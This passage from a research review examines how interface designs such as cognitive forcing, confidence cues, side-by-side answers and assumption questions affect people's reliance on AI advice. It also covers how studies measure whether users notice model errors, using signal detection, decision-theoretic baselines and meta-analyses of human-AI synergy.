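Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to stop and think before they decide. Doctors were already using checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" this way when Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people form a general impression of whether the AI is competent and rarely examine each explanation.

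The study's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a confidence figure. Others had one of three kinds of pause: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

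When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people who saw its advice at once followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those with a pause. Only 8 per cent of people who saw the advice at once found the right ingredient, against 27 per cent of those with a pause and 49 per cent of those working without AI. Pauses helped, but people would still have done better on these questions without the advice. The three kinds of pause did not differ reliably.

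Across all the questions, people with a pause were no better at finding the right ingredient than those who saw the advice at once (57 against 56 per cent). Since a pause clearly helped when the AI was wrong, these averages imply that it slightly reduced accuracy when the AI was right. People also found the system more complex with a pause, and tended to give lower ratings to the designs that best protected them from wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, a pause reliably helped only people who enjoyed demanding mental work to choose the whole replacement correctly.

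*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of making people more careful with advice from a language model. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jelly beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw plain advice. The other three saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, advice with the model's less probable words highlighted, or an argument or calculation that did not state the answer.

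The researchers used measures close to relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. They also counted cases where the user and the model were both wrong in different ways. In the table, any noticeable movement towards the model's estimate for the jars counts as following it.

| Task | Design | Followed helpful advice | Resisted unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
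| Logic | Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Logic | Highlighted words | 52% | 62% |
| Logic | Answer left unstated | 58% | 63% |
| Jars | Plain advice | 91% | 15% |
| Jars | Reminder to verify | 91% | 22% |
| Jars | Highlighted words | 93% | 23% |
| Jars | Answer left unstated | 67% | 43% |

On the logic questions, highlighting words and leaving the answer unstated each made people better at resisting unhelpful advice. Each also seemed to make people less willing to follow helpful advice, but those falls could be due to chance. With the jars, leaving the answer unstated clearly had both effects, raising resistance to unhelpful advice by 28 points and reducing the use of helpful advice by 24. It also made people take much longer.

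Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is helpful. If helpful and unhelpful advice were equally common, the change with the jars would add 14 good decisions in every 100 and remove 12. If four-fifths of the advice were helpful, it would add about 6 and remove 19. A pause that suits a weak model may therefore do harm when the developer replaces that model with a better one.

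Only the reminder improved the balance between following helpful and unhelpful advice, and only on the logic questions. This result barely reached statistical significance, and the researchers made 36 such comparisons, so it may be a fluke. A permanent reminder may also lose its effect as people get used to it. None of the designs significantly improved participants' final performance on either task. Because even the plain-advice group answered before seeing the advice, the experiment tested what each design adds to that pause.

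For longer tasks, a question may be more useful than a delay. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft it produced. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most without increasing mental effort, but participants found the what-if question more helpful. Combining the two was no improvement.

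Bo's results show that when overreliance falls, people can also reject more good work. Still, asking about assumptions is a promising way to expose a gap in concepts or viewpoint. If the caseworker answers first, she can see that her order differs from the assistant's, but not why. If she asks what the assistant's plan takes for granted, she might find assumptions such as "need means low income" or "families come first".

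### Showing several answers side by side

An interface can also make differences easier to see by showing two or more answers together. If one assistant ranks tenants by income and another by risk of eviction, the caseworker can see which tenants change places depending on the definition used. If one answer mentions the children and another mentions the years of waiting, the caseworker can see what each left out. People rarely make this comparison themselves. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, comparing answers from several chatbots was one of the least common ways of checking.

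The closest evidence is a study by Westwood and colleagues, in which readers noticed a political slant when they compared answers. The researchers didn't test whether such comparisons help people make a decision or recognise a difference in concepts.

Several models can have the same gap in their knowledge because developers train them on much of the same public text, sometimes including text that other models wrote, and adjust them with similar methods. If most web pages describe an old allocation rule, every model may repeat it.

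Agreement among models can be much weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models share a source of error. Suppose, for example, that three models each get 20 per cent of yes-or-no questions about a town's rules wrong. If their errors are unrelated, a unanimous answer is wrong about 1.5 per cent of the time. If all three instead repeat the same outdated rule on 10 per cent of questions, and their other errors remain unrelated, each model is still wrong 20 per cent of the time overall, but a unanimous answer is wrong about 14 per cent of the time.

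Since one model's answers can vary between runs, an interface that compares models should run each model more than once and mark only the differences that persist.

Designers can instead ask one model to answer from several stated perspectives, such as those of a tenants' adviser, a landlord and the housing authority. This makes the priorities explicit and does not depend on differences between models. All the answers still draw on the same training data, so they are unlikely to expose a data gap. They may also caricature the people they are supposed to represent. For a concept gap, the interface could adapt the paired rankings suggested in the previous section by keeping the priorities fixed and applying two definitions of need.

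### Matching the design to the gap

| Gap | Design element | What the user might notice | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Label for cases unlike the training data | The model has seen few such cases | Fairly strong, but only for narrow prediction models |
| Data | Confidence figure or hedged wording | The model finds the question hard | Strong for changing people's confidence, weak for improving decisions |
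| Data, sometimes concept | Dated excerpt from a source | The rule is out of date or defines a word differently | Moderate for source links, though most people ignored them; little for excerpts |
| Concept or viewpoint | Question about a plan's assumptions | "Need" means low income, or families come first | One experiment found less overreliance, but did not test for these gaps |
| Concept | Rankings under two definitions | Some applicants change places | No direct test |
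| Viewpoint | Description instead of an instruction | The decision still requires a choice of priorities | One large experiment with an early language model; good advice lost influence too |
| Viewpoint | Answers from several models or perspectives | One answer omits an argument that another includes | Indirect, from readers asked to judge political slant |
| Any | Answering first, waiting or requesting advice | The user's answer differs from the model's | Moderate for reducing overreliance, weak for better decisions overall |

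## Testing whether users notice a mismatch

Most of the experiments described so far recorded whether people followed a model, not whether they noticed anything wrong with it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish three things that researchers tend to merge: suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and relying on it. All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined suspicion. If an interface makes people follow fewer wrong answers, a study of reliance alone may not show whether they spotted the errors or became warier of all answers.

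### A study that could show an interface works

Suppose that the housing office is considering a new screen on which the assistant states, beside each answer, what it took "need" to mean. The office wants to know whether this helps caseworkers notice a concept gap. One group would use the old screen and another the new one, to decide which households belong on the list for emergency interviews. The study would need these steps:

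1. **Seed one known gap.** In some files the assistant judges need by income, and in the rest by the risk of eviction, which is the office's definition. It has all the relevant facts and follows the office's priorities throughout, so no other gap can explain what participants notice.
2. **Keep matched cases without the gap.** Every file exists in both versions, and each participant sees only one of them. Some files should have a gap but a correct answer, and others a surprising answer but no gap. Otherwise participants could do well by flagging whatever looked wrong.
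3. **Measure the person alone and the AI alone.** Participants answer before they see the assistant's answer, and a further group works without it. The researchers score the assistant on the same files.
4. **Ask about detection and record the decision.** After each file, participants say whether the assistant used the office's definition. The question may itself make people suspicious, so half of them should answer it only at the end.
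5. **Choose whether to give feedback.** Half of each group learns the correct answer after every file and the other half does not. None of the 74 studies that Berger and colleagues reanalysed had varied feedback in this way.
6. **Set the sample size from the smallest effect that matters.** The office decides in advance how large an improvement would justify changing the screen.

The last step often needs more people than researchers recruit. Suppose the office would change the screen only if it raised correct decisions from 80 to at least 83 per cent. The researchers would need about 2,600 decisions with each screen to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If every decision were independent, 131 people per screen judging 20 files each would be enough. But one person's decisions tend to be similar, and even a modest correlation of 0.05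 raises the number to about 256 people per screen. Detecting a gain of 1.5 points would take more than 1,000 per screen. The experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis averaged about 309 participants each.

The study also needs many different seeded files. If it uses only a few, a quirk of those files could produce the result, as may have happened with the contradictions in Theta's answers.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

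Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they raise the alarm. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who have to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. With hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, the two measures are

Sensitivity: d′ = Φ⁻¹(h) − Φ⁻¹(f)

Criterion: c = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(h) + Φ⁻¹(f)]

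The function Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A rate of 0.60 becomes 0.253 and a rate of 0.30 becomes −0.524. A user who notices 60 per cent of the gaps and wrongly suspects a gap in 30 per cent of the other cases therefore has a sensitivity of 0.253 − (−0.524), or about 0.78. Someone guessing would score 0, so this user detects the gap better than chance.

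Acting on these suspicions still makes the user less accurate. In the earlier worked example, the user gets 78.5 per cent of answers right by overriding the model at these rates, compared with 80 per cent by always following it.

The criterion affects this result as well as the sensitivity. A low criterion means that the user suspects a gap readily, and a high one that the user seldom does:

| User | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Right answers |
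|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects most cases | 90.4% | 70.0% | 0.78 | −0.91 | 74.0% |
| User in the example | 60.0% | 30.0% | 0.78 | 0.14 | 78.5% |
| Overrides only when very sure | 15.3% | 3.6% | 0.78 | 1.41 | 80.2% |
| Detects gaps better | 60.0% | 10.0% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 81.5% |

In this example, a user with a sensitivity of 0.78 can gain at most about 0.2 percentage points over always following the model, and only by ignoring most suspicions. An interface would have to improve users' sensitivity to increase that gain much. Researchers who measured only detection would count this result as a success, while those who measured only accuracy couldn't tell whether to work on users' sensitivity or their criterion.

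Counting only hits would make the most suspicious user look best. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on tests of how well people work with AI, therefore recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors and scoring false alarms too. To correct for small numbers, it adds a half to the hits and one to the number of gaps. A participant who finds all five seeded gaps would otherwise have a hit rate of 1, which makes d′ infinite. The corrected rate is 5.5 ÷ 6, or 0.92. The same correction applies to false alarms.

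The study should also use a realistic proportion of seeded files where it can, because people may report a gap more readily if half the files contain one than if one in twenty does. If gaps are very rare, this will require more files.

### When an answer counts as a mistake

A participant who misses a mismatch may have had no way of finding it. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024; published in 2025 under a new title), Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if a perfectly rational person with the same information could have worked out the best decision. They examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of these, the task had a correct answer and the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information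 to work out the best decision in at least one condition.

In one of their invented examples, people use a model that predicts delays to decide whether to book flights. Participants know that the model is 80 per cent accurate and see its confidence figure, but nobody tells them how common delays are or exactly what the figure measures. If people who also see explanations follow more wrong predictions, the experimenters might conclude that explanations cause overreliance. But even a rational participant could not have worked out the chance of a delay, so the experiment partly measures whose guesses happened to match the experimenters' assumptions.

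Participants also need to know what each error costs. In another version of the example, a participant gains 50 cents for booking a flight that leaves on time and loses a dollar for booking one that is late. Turning down a late flight earns 80 cents, and turning down a punctual one costs 50 cents. With these payments, it makes sense to book only if the chance of a delay is below about 36 per cent. Someone who estimates a 40 per cent chance of a delay should turn the flight down, even though it will probably leave on time. If the researchers counted only right and wrong answers, they would usually mark this choice as a mistake. Only 7 of the 39 experiments used the same scoring to pay participants and to analyse their answers.

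The housing study can address these criticisms. The researchers would tell participants how the office defines need, roughly how often the assistant uses another definition, and how heavily each kind of error counts. They would provide practice files with answers, pay participants by the score used in the analysis, and compare results with the best score possible given the information participants have, which may be well below 100 per cent.

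Hullman and colleagues also distinguish four ways people can lose performance, and each would suggest a different change to the screen. A caseworker might have the wrong idea of how common gaps are (prior loss) or overlook the definition on the screen (receiver loss). She might read the definition without becoming more doubtful (updating loss), or doubt the answer and accept it anyway (optimization loss). Larger print, for example, would help only a caseworker who had overlooked the definition.

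Telling participants to expect gaps creates a problem, because it makes them more likely to look for gaps. Blanchard and colleagues note that people using an organisation's chatbot are usually trying to finish a task, not to judge the chatbot's accuracy. The study could therefore include a second group that receives no warning. The warned group would show whether people can detect the gap, and the unwarned group whether they do so in ordinary work. On Hullman and colleagues' account, the researchers could still conclude that the screen changed the unwarned group's decisions, but not that those who missed the gap had decided badly.

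### Better than the person, or better than both

Whether an interface appears to work also depends on what the researchers compare it with. Augmentation means that a person does better with AI than without it. Synergy is a harder standard to meet, because the person and the AI together must do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found augmentation on average but not synergy.

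They have since built a version that updates itself, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in which AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the results. The run of October 2026 covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. In the table, positive numbers mean that the person and AI together did better than the comparison, measured in standard deviations (Hedges' g):

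| Review | Kind of AI | Compared with the person alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Mostly not generative | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| AutoAnalysis, 2026 | Generative | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

Newer AI has therefore not removed the shortfall. AI helps most people do better than they would alone, but in studies that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

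The second result is based on much less evidence, 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured the AI by itself. Those who did may have studied different kinds of task from those who didn't. Removing eight outlying experiments shrinks the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20, which is still statistically significant. The gain over people alone is also less certain than it appears, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when journals publish small studies mainly if they succeed.

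Results varied widely between experiments in both comparisons, so neither average predicts what would happen in a particular office. The review covers only peer-reviewed papers in English and combines different measures, including speed, accuracy and creative quality. The AI agents may also have missed or misread studies. In samples of 30 papers at each stage, a second AI model agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83 per cent of the decisions about which papers to include. It found no errors in the extracted figures it checked, but these checks were small.

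Explanations show why the choice of comparison matters. In the worked example, the person alone is right 70 per cent of the time and the AI alone 80 per cent. Suppose that when the two disagree, people follow the AI 50 per cent of the time if it is right and 40 per cent if it is wrong. Explanations then raise both figures by 25 points:

| | Person and AI together | Compared with the person alone | Compared with the AI alone |
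|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 76.4% | +6.4 points | −3.6 points |
| With explanations | 78.9% | +8.9 points | −1.1 points |

With explanations, people followed the AI's advice more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. A researcher who compared their accuracy only with that of people working alone would correctly report that explanations had increased the benefit of AI. But if explanations persuaded everyone to follow the AI every time, accuracy would reach 80 per cent, ten points above people alone, without anyone noticing an error. Only a score above 80 per cent would show that people were adding something of their own.

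Within one experiment, an increase in joint accuracy raises the gain over people alone and the gain over the better of person and AI by the same amount. Across experiments, one gain can be larger while the other is smaller. Suppose one experiment tests AI with explanations on a task where people score 60 per cent alone, the AI scores 90 and the two together score 80. Another tests AI without explanations on a task where the person and the AI each score 75 per cent alone and 77 together. The experiment with explanations shows a larger gain over people alone (20 points compared with 2), but it shows a loss of 10 points against the better of the two, where the other shows a gain of 2. The difference between the tasks could account for both results.

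This may help to explain two findings that appear to conflict. AutoAnalysis found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Berger and colleagues' reanalysis of the 2024 data found that explanations without feedback were associated with people and AI together doing worse than the better of the two alone. Neither finding shows what effect the explanations had. AutoAnalysis also found better results against both baselines when people and AI divided the work, but this too could reflect the choice of tasks.

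An interface should also do better than asking a colleague. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI answer independently and, if their answers differ, a second person decides. In simulations using more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, the procedure beat giving people the AI's advice in every dataset, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. People who received advice had mostly kept their own answers when the AI disagreed, switching 34 per cent of the time when it was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The procedure needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, so the housing office would have to weigh the extra staff time against the cost of a new screen.

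That study also uses signal detection, but there a hit means following correct advice and a false alarm means following wrong advice. Its averages imply a sensitivity of only about 0.4 and a strong tendency to reject advice. Comparing hit rates across papers therefore requires checking what each paper counts as a hit.

### Results that can mislead

Trust ratings are a poor substitute for recording what people do. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people choosing cars found AI search more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions. Ratings can still show whether people would tolerate an interface, which matters if the most protective designs are also the least popular.

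Counting agreement as reliance is a less obvious error. In the worked example, the person and the model give the same answer in 62 per cent of cases even if the person never looks at the model's answer. So 62 per cent agreement in a study might reflect no reliance. Eight of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review reported how often people agreed with the AI, though all eight used other measures too.

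Participants in most experiments also have little to lose. In nearly half of the experiments in that review, the task was not relevant to the participants' expertise, and about a third used a simulated AI. Paying for accuracy helps, but a bonus of a few pounds is not the same as having to face a family you turned away, as a caseworker would. Researchers could make the test more realistic by placing files with seeded errors among a caseworker's ordinary work. They would have to use closed cases, or intercept the answer before it affected anyone, because an error could otherwise leave a household homeless.

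A single session can underestimate or overestimate how well people notice a mismatch. They may not have had time to learn where the assistant is weak, or they may still be more attentive than they will be once the work is routine. The paid testers who worked with Claude Code refused dangerous commands less often as the session went on. The office should repeat the test after a few weeks of normal use.

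Changes in the model can make a good result obsolete. If caseworkers with the new screen are right 83 per cent of the time and the assistant alone is right 80 per cent of the time, the screen has produced synergy. If an update raises the assistant to 90 per cent and the caseworkers still reach 83, they would do seven points better by following it every time. The office can run the new model on the same seeded files, but it should also check that the seeded gaps still resemble the new model's.

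Studies of viewpoint have no correct decision to score participants against. Researchers can still score whether participants notice a mismatch, because they know what priorities they gave the assistant. They would record each participant's priorities some weeks beforehand, then assign an assistant that shares them or one that doesn't. The same assistant can supply both the seeded cases and the matched ones. For example, an assistant that puts families first differs in viewpoint from a caseworker who favours people who have waited longest, but shares the viewpoint of her colleague who favours families. If participants' decisions move towards the assistant's priorities, the researchers can report the change without calling it an improvement or a mistake.

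### Which gaps researchers have tested

Researchers have tested data gaps most directly, because they can easily create them by leaving a fact out of a model or training it on only some kinds of cases. In the experiments on young defendants, short biographies and house prices, they knew which cases or facts the model lacked. But even there, they mainly measured predictions or agreement, and did not ask participants in each case whether the model lacked something.

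Viewpoint gaps have had a partial test in Jakesch and colleagues' writing experiment, which provided hit rates but no false-alarm rate.

Hardly any studies have directly tested concept gaps, and nobody has tried the repairs proposed by Subramonyam and colleagues. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with two experiments on models that show the named concepts behind each prediction. A total of 705 participants either classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate or told two species of sparrow apart. Some worked alone, some saw only the model's answer, some also saw its concepts, and some could change the concepts. The model was right on eight of every ten items, and participants received no feedback.

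Participants changed concepts more often when the model had got them wrong. For emails, they changed 22 per cent of the wrong concepts and 9 per cent of the right ones. For sparrows, the figures were 33 and 5 per cent. If a change counts as detection, these rates correspond to sensitivities (d′) of about 0.6 and 1.2. These figures may understate what people noticed, since a person can notice an error without correcting it, and about 35 per cent of those who could change concepts never did. Participants may also have changed some concepts just to see what the model would do.

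Detection helped only with the sparrows, where people were right 88 per cent of the time when they changed a concept and 79 per cent when they did not. With emails, the figures were 82 and 83 per cent. Overall, people who could change concepts were right 83 per cent of the time in both studies, compared with 76 per cent (emails) and 73 per cent (sparrows) for people working alone. That is slightly above the model's 80 per cent, but the researchers compared the groups only with one another.

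Bogani and colleagues tested whether people notice that a model has misread a concept, such as by missing the stripes on a bird's chest, not whether they notice that it means something else by the concept. The email study may have included some differences in meaning by accident, because one of its concepts was "time pressure", and people can reasonably disagree about whether "please reply by Friday" qualifies. Some of the 9 per cent of "right" concepts that participants changed may have been real differences in meaning, but the researchers could not distinguish these from false alarms because they scored every change against the labels in their data.
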